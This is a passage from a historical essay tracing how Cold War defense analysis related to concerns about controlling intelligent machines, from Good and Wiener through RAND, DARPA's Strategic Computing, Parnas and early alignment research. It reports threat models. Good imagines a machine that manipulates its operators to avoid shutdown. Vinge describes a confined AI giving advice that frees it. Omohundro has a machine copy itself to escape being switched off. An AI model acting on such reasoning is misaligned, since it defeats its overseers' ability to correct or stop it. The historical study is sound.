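In the paper, Good thanked "Mrs. Euthie Anthony of IDA" (the Institute for Defense Analyses) for typing it. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he consulted for IDA's Communications Research Division from 1962 to 1964. That division, in Princeton, did mathematical research for the NSA.

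During this period, Good gave the talks behind the paper in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963, and amended it in May 1964. A defense institute was therefore paying him while he wrote about losing control of machines, and one of its employees typed the paper. He told Banks that the less technical staff at Princeton would do almost anything to free the researchers' time. His boss, Richard Leibler, judged people by what they produced and did not care what hours they worked.

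The acknowledgment does not show that IDA asked for the paper or wanted its conclusions. Good believed IDA preferred that he not discuss his work there, apart from a book on estimating probabilities. He also had these ideas before he took the job. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 text in which Good described the explosion, warned that it might lead to a utopia "or to the extermination of the human race," and said it was important to give machines "the aim of serving human beings." That year he was leaving GCHQ, the British government's codebreaking agency, for the Admiralty.

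Defense officials heard about the idea. Campaigne cited it in his 1964 talk, before the paper appeared, but did not discuss docility. He could have learned of it through the Princeton division, though Good had also spoken about it publicly to engineers.

Good and Wiener both worried about what others might do with their discoveries, but they made opposite decisions about secret work. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, Good said in the early 1950s that if he had gone back to pure mathematics, he might have found something important that bad people would use for harm, whereas his work at GCHQ was "pointless but harmless."

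Friends from Bletchley helped keep the subject under discussion in Britain. Donald Michie, who reported the 1973 poll about a "takeover" by machines, had worked with Good on German teleprinter ciphers, and Good called him a good friend. Good's curriculum vitae (2004) lists a 1967 evaluation of the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh, Michie's university, for the British Science Research Council.

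### Switching it off, and the word "extinction"

Turing had suggested turning off the power at strategic moments. In 1970, Good explained why that might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, encourage people to ridicule its opponents, and eventually have those opponents imprisoned or executed. Each step relies on the machine's influence over people, so a lock on the power switch would not help. Good concluded that people should watch a machine's "motivation" as they watch a politician's.

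In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed starting an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that the consequences of an ultraintelligent machine were large enough to justify discussing it early, even if the chance of one arriving soon was small. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but they had not.

Other writers had connected loss of control with competition between countries. In 1966 D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* described American and Soviet defense computers and a machine that takes control of the planet. Muehlhauser quotes another British writer, C. Maxwell Cade, who made the argument in nonfiction that year. Cade argued that a government that withheld information from a superhuman machine would get poor advice from it, while a government that withheld nothing would in effect surrender control. He thought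 that some country would build such a machine anyway, because any major nation that followed its advice would come to dominate the others. He therefore expected competition between countries to lead people to give up control.

Good later came close to this view. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the filmmaker James Barrat, quotes a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 1998. Good wrote that the sentence about survival had been his words "during the Cold War" and that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction." He called people lemmings and thought that, because of international competition, "we cannot prevent the machines from taking over."

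The report of Good's reversal is probably accurate. Barrat quotes a document, and before Good's longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, found it, she had told Barrat that Good had changed his mind. In 2005 Virginia Tech reissued three pages of Good's paper with the original sentence unchanged, but reprints normally keep the original wording, so this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind again. Barrat had thought of Good as an optimist, though Good had mentioned extermination as early as 1959. Good revised the odds because of a race between nations, which he had not used in 1965 to justify building the machine early.

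### What defense analysts meant by control

RAND's analysts worked hard on controlling one dangerous machine, the nuclear bomb. In October 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist, Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, and Albert Madansky, a statistician, completed *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* for the Air Force. They considered detonations caused by a failed part, a mistake, or a disturbed or disloyal person acting on purpose.

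No American bomb had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but they warned that this record gave little assurance of safety. If crews handle bombs 10,000 times without an explosion, the true risk could still be as high as about three in 10,000 each time, because even at that risk there would be a 5 percent chance of so long a clean record. As crews handled more bombs more often, such a risk would become intolerable. Good faced the same statistical problem in his paper. He called estimating the probability of events that have never happened one of the main difficulties of statistical information retrieval, which in his view included the recall of memories.

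Iklé and his colleagues recommended that no one person be able to arm a bomb, that engineers put coded locks on the weapons, and that the Air Force screen people with access to them. The Air Force adopted a two-man rule. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, an idea engineers at the weapons laboratories had also promoted.

Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND analyst, had worked on false alarms. Under the plan known as "fail-safe," bombers that took off on a warning would fly to a set point and turn back unless they received a definite order to attack, so a radio failure would end the mission. On October 5, 1960, a new radar station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. The equipment had worked as designed, but its designers had not considered the moon. Officers doubted the report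 partly because Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York.

Herman Kahn came closest to Wiener's problem. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he imagined a Doomsday Machine, a device buried deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer would connect it to sensors across the United States and set it off automatically if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn wrote that a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought a well-designed Doomsday Machine might beat existing weapons on the first five.

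Kahn rejected the Doomsday Machine mainly because, if deterrence failed even once, it would kill too many people and nobody would have a chance to intervene or make a final decision. He reported that almost everyone he asked also rejected it, except some scientists and engineers who, in his view, overemphasized the single objective of deterrence. Like Wiener's war-game machine, the device is dangerous even when it works perfectly, because it pursues one objective at the expense of everything that objective was meant to protect.

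But Kahn's machine doesn't learn, so anyone can read its rule in advance and see that it is terrible. Wiener's machine works out its own policy from a scoring rule that may look reasonable, so its builders might discover the fault only when it acts. Kahn's remedy was not to build the machine, which is easy to recommend for a device with no other use. A learning machine that plans production or directs air defense would have real benefits, so people would be tempted to build it.

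| What goes wrong | Who considered it | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A bomb's parts fail | Iklé, Aronson and Madansky | Safer designs |
| Someone sets off a bomb without orders | Iklé, Aronson and Madansky | Two people for each step, coded locks, screening |
| Equipment reports an attack that is not happening | Wohlstetter | Bombers that turn back unless ordered on |
| A machine follows a disastrous rule exactly | Kahn | Leave it unbuilt and keep the decision with people |
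| A learning machine achieves the goal its makers wrote down, which is not what they wanted | Wiener | Make sure of the purpose, and imagine the consequences beforehand |
| A machine talks its operators out of switching it off | Good | Watch its motivation, and found an association to study safeguards |

The remedies for nuclear accidents depend on authorized people, acting on good information, wanting the right thing. Two-man rules and locks would not stop two officers from correctly starting a machine that has the wrong goal. Other parts of the work could have helped with Wiener's problem. For example, a machine that stops unless someone renews its orders gives people time to notice a mistake, which the bottle factory's owner did not have. The analysts understood control well enough that they could have asked about it on RAND's automation questionnaires.

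### Explanations for the gap

Sponsors' needs explain much of the difference in effort. The Air Force had thousands of nuclear weapons and would be blamed if one exploded by accident, so it paid a sociologist, a psychiatrist and a statistician to study the risk. No agency owned an intelligent machine, and nobody funded research to follow up Wiener's and Good's lectures and essays.

But sponsors did not simply suppress unwelcome questions. Iklé's group told the Air Force that its perfect record proved little, and Minsky wrote about control while ARPA was paying for his laboratory. Wiener's refusal to do military work may have mattered more. He was the best-known American critic of machine goals, but he had left the circles where officers commissioned studies, and Armer, who had read his article, could leave it unanswered without consequence. This kind of selection can happen without censorship,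 and it fits the weak form of the claim about defense money better than the strong one.

Another explanation is that the machines were too weak. Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program, and Turing had called the danger remote, so a sensible official in 1960 might well have refused to fund research on it. But that is a poor reason for leaving the question off a fifty-year forecast. RAND's panels had estimated dates for a machine with a very high IQ and for direct links between brains and computers, so they could also have said who would be able to switch them off.

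AI researchers also had reason to fear bad publicity. Burck opened his 1964 *Fortune* article with the ancient fear that man-made devices might destroy their makers, citing the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. Wiener had also used the apprentice, to explain a problem of timing, but in the press the story stood for superstition. Researchers who were asking for money and trying to persuade doctors, managers and generals to trust computers did not want their work associated with such stories.

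IBM, a civilian company as well as a defense contractor, had the clearest commercial reason for concern. Pamela McCorduck reports in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), that customers felt threatened by the idea of thinking machines and that shareholders asked why the company was paying for games. Around 1960 IBM cut back its AI research, and its salesmen told customers that computers did only what people told them to do. Samuel's reply to Wiener made nearly the same point more carefully. His job does not fully explain his opinion, because he still held it in 1981, long after he left IBM for Stanford.

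## 1969 to 1993: Strategic Computing and the question of reliability

In October 1969, General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, predicted that "no more than 10 years" separated the United States from an automated battlefield. He had commanded American forces in Vietnam until the year before, and in his speech, *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he said the Army there had plenty of firepower and mobility but often could not find the enemy. He expected sensors, data links and computers to locate and track enemy forces almost instantly, and automated fire control to strike them.

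He looked forward to battlefields where "we can destroy anything we locate." But sensors detect only noises, vibrations and smells, and somebody has to decide whether an enemy soldier made them. Edwards opens *The Closed World* with an Air Force operation that scattered such sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos and relayed their signals to computers in Thailand. The other side learned to fool them with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks. Von Kármán had warned of such decoys in 1945.

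### The Mansfield Amendment

In November 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function or operation. The restriction is known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield. He asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) how officials were applying it, and GAO answered in June 1970 in *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*.

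The Army, Navy and Air Force had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 had funding for the current fiscal year, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2 percent of the research budget. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay. The Air Force dropped a study of migrating swans, which it had funded to reduce collisions with aircraft. The Pentagon had issued no criteria, so reviewers disagreed widely. The Navy's first reviewers disqualified 5 of 200 general physics projects, and their superiors raised the number to 47.

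ARPA disqualified nothing, though the auditors doubted some of its choices, including two projects to forecast international conflict. One was meant to predict countries' alliances and wars five to ten years ahead from attributes such as wealth, size and power. The auditors thought the work might suit the State Department better, but ARPA justified it as an aid to long-range planning. A scientist who wanted to study machines with the wrong goals would also have had to name a military function, which would have been harder because no military service had such a machine.

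The amendment had less direct effect than its reputation suggests. ARPA's director testified that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968, before the law passed, and had pushed the work toward defense. The law made them put each project's relevance in writing. The next year Congress relaxed the wording to require only a potential relationship to a military function.

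The change affected AI laboratories more through paperwork and targets than through funding cuts. Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line, which his superiors and Congress could then examine. According to the National Research Council, money for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not shrink much, but ARPA demanded interim reports and more tangible results. Licklider had once assured researchers that the military needed solutions to most of the problems they would meet, but now they had to specify which ones.

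Roberts's speech program shows how hard it was to set a target. In 1971 he committed $3 million a year for five years and wanted a machine that understood 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers settled on 1,000 words, from a few speakers in a quiet room. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had specified the test in detail beforehand, so researchers and managers disagreed about whether the program had succeeded, and the agency canceled the program's second phase. When the agency returned to speech research in 1984, it first agreed on the tests with researchers.

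### Japan as the rival

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The ten-year project started the following spring.

Edward Feigenbaum, who had toured Soviet computing centers for the Air Force in 1960, was by now a Stanford professor and the leading promoter of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that Japan might dominate the industry. *What is DARPA's Strategic Computing Program?* (2019), a Mediagust blog post that draws on a history of the program, reports that in June 1983 he told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and called it "the manifest destiny of computing."

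By treating such machines as inevitable, Feigenbaum left room to ask only who would build them, not whether they should exist or on what conditions. Because Japan was an ally, the commercial threat it posed had to become a military one before it could justify defense spending. A Pentagon advisory panel, discussed below, made that connection when it wrote that Japanese success might reduce the American lead in military technology.

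The scare's influence on DARPA is harder to establish. The executive summary of the agency's plan does not mention Japan. It promises defenses against "massed forces," which at the time mainly meant the Soviet Union and its allies. The panel insisted that the military programs were not "knee-jerk responses" to the Japanese project, and the Pentagon had ordered the panel's study in January 1983, five months before Feigenbaum testified. The scare probably did more to persuade Congress than to start the work. One congressional staff member recommended that DARPA spend "a substantially higher amount" than it had requested.

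The Japanese project ended in 1992 without overtaking American industry, and the ministry offered its software free to anyone. As with Soviet cybernetics, Americans had mistaken a foreign government's ambitions for a forecast of what its engineers would deliver.

### How DARPA asked for the money

Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, disagreed about how to present the program. Kahn wanted to build up machine intelligence in general and thought there was little point in promising particular products. Cooper believed outsiders would want to know, in the historians' words, "How will it serve the defense mission?" Kahn gave way, and the plan promised three military demonstrations. This account comes from Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on the standard history, Roland and Shiman's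 *Strategic Computing* (2002).

This is unusually direct evidence that the need for money changed the form of a forecast, though it changed the spending much less. Of the $50 million DARPA budgeted for the first year, $6 million was for the military applications, $26 million for general technology, and most of the rest for tools and facilities. The budget was to rise to $95 million and then $150 million, and to total about $600 million over five years. By 1993 the agency had spent more than $1 billion, according to War on the Rocks.

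DARPA published the plan, *Strategic Computing*, on October 28, 1983. *Strategic Computing* begins its military case with a radar that had failed in a recent conflict. Designers had built the radar to follow maneuvering aircraft and ignore decoys. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent in four aircraft close together that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar kept aiming near the middle of the group, which was soon empty sky, and lost all four. The remedy was logically simple, but soldiers in the field had no way to enter it. Programmers at home took several days to recreate the situation, rewrite the software, and have it flown to the radar sites.

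DARPA's planners concluded that computers needed to be more intelligent. An expert system keeps its knowledge in separate rules, such as "if one echo becomes several, follow each of them," so people can change a rule without rewriting the program. It can also list the rules behind a decision. The planners hoped to bring such systems out of the laboratory in three demonstrations.

| Demonstration | What it was to do | Computing the planners thought it needed |
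|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Cross up to 50 km of country at speeds up to 60 km per hour, choosing its route and avoiding obstacles | About 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second, and 10 to 100 billion instructions a second for vision |
| Pilot's associate | Talk with the pilot, take over chores and detect faults early | Several thousand rules just to monitor the basic flight systems, processed perhaps 100 times faster than was then possible |
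| Battle management for an aircraft carrier group | Infer the enemy's intentions, simulate possible responses, rank them, and write orders for the one the commander chose | About 20,000 rules and 10 billion instructions a second |

Existing expert systems averaged about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. The most powerful conventional computers ran 30 to 40 million instructions a second, and the vehicle's vision alone needed hundreds or thousands of times that speed.

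Under this plan, people would still choose the goals. The planners wrote that intelligent machines would free people "to define objectives and to render judgments." A person would give the vehicle a destination and some constraints on its route, and the vehicle would work out the rest. It could do anything the constraints failed to rule out, such as driving through a field hospital. The battle management system would also revise its own rules after each phase of a fight. Wiener had warned in 1960 about this combination of incomplete instructions and machines that change their own rules.

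The planners saw part of the difficulty. They reported that commanders worried about autonomous systems during the transition from peace to war, when the rules of engagement may change quickly. They also wrote that defense against nuclear missiles would have to react so fast that it would probably require "almost complete reliance" on automation, although the decisions would be very complex and unpredictable. They presented these dangers as reasons to build more capable machines.

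### What the Pentagon asked its advisers

On January 20, 1983, Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, to study military uses for the new computers. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, led the task force. He had worked with Feigenbaum since 1965 on DENDRAL, an early expert system that deduced the structure of molecules. Its members included Robert Everett, one of SAGE's designers, and Frederick Brooks, who had managed the software for IBM's largest computers in the 1960s.

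In a letter reprinted in the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), DeLauer asked the task force for a list of high-priority uses for the new computers, an estimate of their effect on military missions, advice on putting them into service, an investment strategy, and any changes in government, industry or universities that would help. He told the task force to assume that powerful, compact machines would exist by the 1990s, and suggested that they might help against increasingly strong adversaries. He did not ask whether commanders would be able to trust the machines' judgment or overrule it.

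DARPA had requested the study, according to Defense Science Board minutes, and Cooper was its official sponsor. Its members still volunteered warnings when they delivered their final report in January 1985. They fully supported the three demonstrations, but cautioned that nobody knew exactly how to give a vehicle adequate vision, let a pilot converse freely with a computer, or make a computer understand a changing battle. Researchers had solved only "primitive toy problems" in those areas.

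The task force compared a laboratory demonstration with life-or-death use in combat. A demonstration might use 10,000 facts and 100 rules and take a day to answer. In combat, the same system might need 10 million facts and 10,000 rules, and would have one second to answer. Until recently, rules had cost about $1,000 each, so 10,000 would have cost $10 million. To write them, engineers would need "a full rational understanding of the human behavior" they wanted to imitate. This was a warning about specification, since experts often cannot state everything they know, and a program built from their rules lacks whatever they left out.

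Members disagreed about how soon any of this would work, so they signed separate appendices, some of which contradicted each other. They agreed that programs had become too complex for any single person to understand, and that this caused "well-founded anxiety." They proposed expert systems that would translate running code back into a readable description and flag any part that did not match its documentation, which they thought might help answer critics of unmanageably complex systems. Such a tool could catch mistakes and sabotage, but it would not flag a program that correctly carried out a bad plan.

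### What the demonstrations achieved

By 1987 the land vehicle could follow a paved road at about 20 kilometers per hour. DARPA had planned for a top speed three times as high and for driving across open country, and it soon ended the project. The pilot's associate ran in simulators and never entered service. The battle management work did best. The Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii used an expert system to work out how to replace ships that were no longer ready for duty, a planning task with reliable data and time to check the answer.

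The National Research Council describes contractors struggling with the program's most visible milestones, either because the AI fell short or because it could not be integrated into larger systems. But federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share for applied work rose from 58 to 69 percent. *Computing, research, and war* dates the military's practice of tying AI research to specific products only to the 1980s, although Roberts had set numerical goals for speech before then. By either account, support had come to depend partly on the promise of products.

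In 1987 the mathematician Jacob Schwartz took charge of DARPA's computing research and cut back AI. He compared the agency's approach to that of a swimmer who paddles toward a goal regardless of the currents, and said it should act like a surfer who waits for the right wave. He objected to Cooper's promises of particular machines by particular dates, because he thought an agency could recognize when a field was ready but not forecast it. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, also suggests that many of the program's goals were premature. The program turned toward supercomputers and networks. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* says it is misleading to call the whole effort a failure.

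### "Situations nobody foresaw"

Severo Ornstein had worked on SAGE early in his career. By 1981 he was at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California. Xerox was known as a place where computer scientists could work without DARPA money. That year he joined colleagues on a mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. The group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), modeled on an existing physicians' organization. In *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, Finn and DuPont (2020) trace its first decade using archives and interviews.

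In 1984 Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman published CPSR's assessment of Strategic Computing. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated, and therefore should not make decisions with potentially devastating consequences. They also feared that faith in such systems would give leaders a false sense of security.

DARPA had started from the same fact. Its planners thought the radar failed because it was too rigid, so they wanted machines that could reason about surprises. CPSR answered that this reasoning would also depend on what the machines' makers had imagined. An expert system with no rule for a situation may stop, or it may apply the nearest rule it has and produce a confident wrong answer. A commander could check its list of reasons to see which rules it used, but the list would not show that a rule was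 missing.

The planners' best reply was that people could correct a rule quickly. This works for the radar, because its crew could see that it had lost the aircraft, and there would be another raid in which to use the corrected rule. It fails in cases such as nuclear war, where there would be no chance to use a correction after the first mistake.

Members of CPSR disagreed about whether to call military computing morally wrong or make only technical objections, on which they had professional authority. Suchman often led these discussions. A technical objection is easier for a general to accept, but it no longer applies if engineers fix the fault. Forty years later, Suchman helped examine the Defense Department's grant solicitations for AI.

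Smith, CPSR's first president, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that the deeper difficulty lay in the simplified model of the world that a program's specification describes. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets its specification, but no proof can show that the model includes everything that matters. His example was the radar station in Greenland that reported the rising moon as a missile attack in 1960, even though a programmer could have proved that its computer was working correctly.

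### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The Strategic Defense Initiative was separate from Strategic Computing, but DARPA's planners had expected missile defense, in particular, to rely almost completely on automation. The initiative's managers asked David Parnas, a leading authority on software design, to join a panel on the computing it would require. He resigned in June 1985, after one meeting.

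Parnas was a Navy consultant who had helped design software for the A-7 attack aircraft. He told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), which includes the essays he sent with his resignation, he wrote that his conclusions were not based on political judgments.

His argument began with the difference between software and other engineered things. An engineer who loads a bridge with 10 tons and then with 20 can be fairly confident how it will behave under 15, because small changes in load usually have small effects. In a program, changing one bit can send the computer down a different path, so engineers can't infer much from two tests about a case between them. Testing every case is hopeless because a program that depends on just 100 yes-or-no conditions has about 10^30 combinations,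 and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Programmers usually release software, watch it fail in use and fix it. Parnas explained why that would not work here. The designers could not know in advance what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like, and nobody could test the whole system in a realistic nuclear attack. A real attack would be over in minutes, too fast for people to step in or repair anything. Even if the program happened to work, its users would never have good reason to trust it.

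He did not expect AI to help. He wrote that rules taken from human experts turn out to be incomplete and inconsistent, and that programmers patch them by adding a rule whenever they find a case that goes wrong. The result is a program whose behavior people understand poorly and cannot easily predict. DARPA, by contrast, had praised expert systems because their rules were easy to change.

That July, John McCarthy, who had organized the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, replied in *Computing for SDI* (1985) that "there is no law of computer science" against verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but Parnas's argument did not depend on such a law. A proof requires a precise statement of what the program should do, and nobody could write one for a program meant to stop an attack whose form the Soviet Union would choose.

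The program's managers had a stronger answer from the Eastport Study Group, a panel they had commissioned, which reported in December 1985 that the software was feasible if designers gave up tight central control. Each station would fight its own part of the battle with little coordination, so one program's failure would not spread and engineers could test stations separately. This design reduces the risk of total collapse but does less to prevent shared errors, because identical software in every station would misidentify the same unexpected decoy at the same time.

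The Strategic Defense Initiative's planned system was never built, so the dispute over its software was never settled in practice. Scientific American's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) warned that reliable software for the system might be impossible. Five years later, an Air Force captain at the Naval Postgraduate School was still sorting the arguments in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (Adams, 1990). The Pentagon dropped the original goal and renamed the program in 1993.

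On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to track it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and stored one tenth slightly inaccurately. After 100 hours of continuous operation, its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the computer looked for it in the wrong place. The designers had expected crews to move and restart the batteries often. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

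### Wrong goals and resistance to correction

Parnas's critics and supporters mostly discussed software that would break, as the Patriot's clock did when it drifted against its makers' intentions. But the argument about specifications also covers software that works as specified. Suppose engineers define a hostile missile as any object that rises from Soviet territory on a certain path, and the system follows that definition and shoots down a rocket carrying cosmonauts. Its makers would be horrified, even though it did what they wrote down. This invented case is a small example of misalignment, and the reasoning that Smith and Parnas published in 1985 applies to it directly.

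The critics also described how people lose control of a system because it acts faster than they do, a problem Wiener had already raised. CPSR and Parnas recommended not building such a system, as Herman Kahn had recommended for the Doomsday Machine.

They did not ask whether a machine might resist correction. Parnas worried instead that people would have no time to intervene. In 1970, Good had imagined a machine that manipulates its operators so that they never switch it off. To do that, a system has to model its operators and plan around them, and the expert systems of the 1980s did neither.

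The weakness of the machines and CPSR's decision to argue from what computer professionals knew about existing systems explain this omission better than defense money does. CPSR opposed the Pentagon's program from a laboratory that did not depend on it, yet left out the question just as DARPA did. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took the question up again at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993.

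## 1993 to 2021: how forecasting methods and the race argument reached AI risk research

Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in March 1993. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterward. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

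Over the next three decades the subject passed from science fiction writers and philosophers to research institutes, intelligence officials and finally RAND. A citation, a contract or a person's career can document a link between this work and Cold War forecasting, but a shared idea alone does not, since two people can think of the same thing independently.

Vinge quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, along with the condition that it be docile, but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge replied that a machine might think a million times faster than its keepers, so each minute for them would give it almost two years to devise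 "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He also considered building rules into the machine, as Asimov had imagined, but thought rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, so competitors would prefer machines without them.

He also expected competition to keep governments from stopping progress, even if all of them understood the danger and were "in deadly fear of it." He wrote that the economic, military or even artistic advantage of every advance in automation is so great that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first."

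Armer and Schlesinger had cited a rival as a reason to spend more, whereas Vinge cited unnamed rivals as a reason to expect that nobody would stop. His argument is weaker because he also believed that the winner could not control what it had built. A government that agreed with him on both points would gain nothing by finishing first. He could answer that each step before the last brings an advantage, and that nobody knows which step is the last. That argument is stronger than the one he made, and it depends on people being unable to see the danger coming.

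Vinge quoted at length a passage that Good wrote while consulting for IDA, which documents one link to defense-funded work. Vinge's race argument resembles the Cold War ones, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that he drew on them. His annotated sources include novels, short stories and works on biology and physics, but no RAND study.

Vinge also described a second route to superhuman intelligence, in which people and computers work together more and more closely. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, whereas RAND's panel had expected a machine to score above 150 on its own by 1990. He suggested "human/computer symbiosis in art," which echoed Licklider, though Vinge did not cite him. He had hoped this route would be safer, but decided it might create a sinister elite, and that a machine built from scratch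 might be kinder than people with enhanced intelligence, whose ancestors had evolved to fight.

### Alignment research outside the defense budget

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer aged twenty, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two private backers. Its name came from Vinge's term. He first wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, but within a few years he decided that giving it the right goals was the harder and more urgent problem.

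In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky combined Good's intelligence explosion with an argument about goals. He argued that engineers could build minds of many kinds and that most possible goals leave no room for human welfare, although people tend to assume that a very clever machine will want roughly what clever people want. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a similar point in 2003 with the example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth into factories. He later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Burck had assumed the opposite in *Fortune* in 1964.

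Turing needed such a premise to show that clever machines would take control. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, came closer to supplying it in 2008. He argued that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Suppose a machine's only goal is to prove a theorem. It has a 70 percent chance of succeeding if its operators may switch it off partway, and a 95 percent chance if it first copies itself to another computer. A machine that picks the action most likely to achieve its goal will copy itself, although nobody made survival one of its goals. The conclusion holds only if the machine chooses this way and its goal includes nothing about obeying its operators.

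Omohundro used expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and chooses the action with the highest total. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form at Princeton in 1944. RAND, which von Neumann advised, did much to develop the related mathematics. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game now known as the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950. Richard Bellman worked out dynamic programming there in the same decade. In his method, the value of a situation is the reward available now plus the value of the situation that follows. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is based on the same idea.

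Yudkowsky and Omohundro's use of defense-funded mathematics is therefore documented, but the question they applied it to did not come from that work. They used tools that RAND's analysts had used to choose bombers and study deterrence to describe a machine that might work against its owners. Yudkowsky also built his own decision theory around a puzzle that William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, had invented about a choice that someone else has already predicted.

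Even Yudkowsky's best-known example of a machine that learns the wrong thing was a military story. In it, Army researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it classifies every test photograph correctly. It fails in the field because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Hubert Dreyfus had told a version of the story years earlier. Nobody has traced it to a documented experiment, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

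Private donors paid for most of this work. They included Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Peter Thiel, who cofounded Palantir, which sells software to intelligence agencies. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, who had grown rich writing about computers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

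Alignment researchers went back to earlier writers whom the forecasters had not answered. Yudkowsky and Bostrom cited Good. When Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard AI textbook, began working on alignment in the 2010s, he quoted Wiener's 1960 warning about the purposes we give machines.

### A race in numbers

Vinge had asserted that competition overrides caution. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 FHI technical report, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out, under simple assumptions, how much caution competitors would give up.

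In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so taking more care slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

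Suppose two teams are racing with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither knows either team's capability, and both have chosen a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by 0.5, so it gains about 0.005. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster rises by 0.01, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel, so the teams are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player can improve on alone. In general, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

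Armstrong and his coauthors also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

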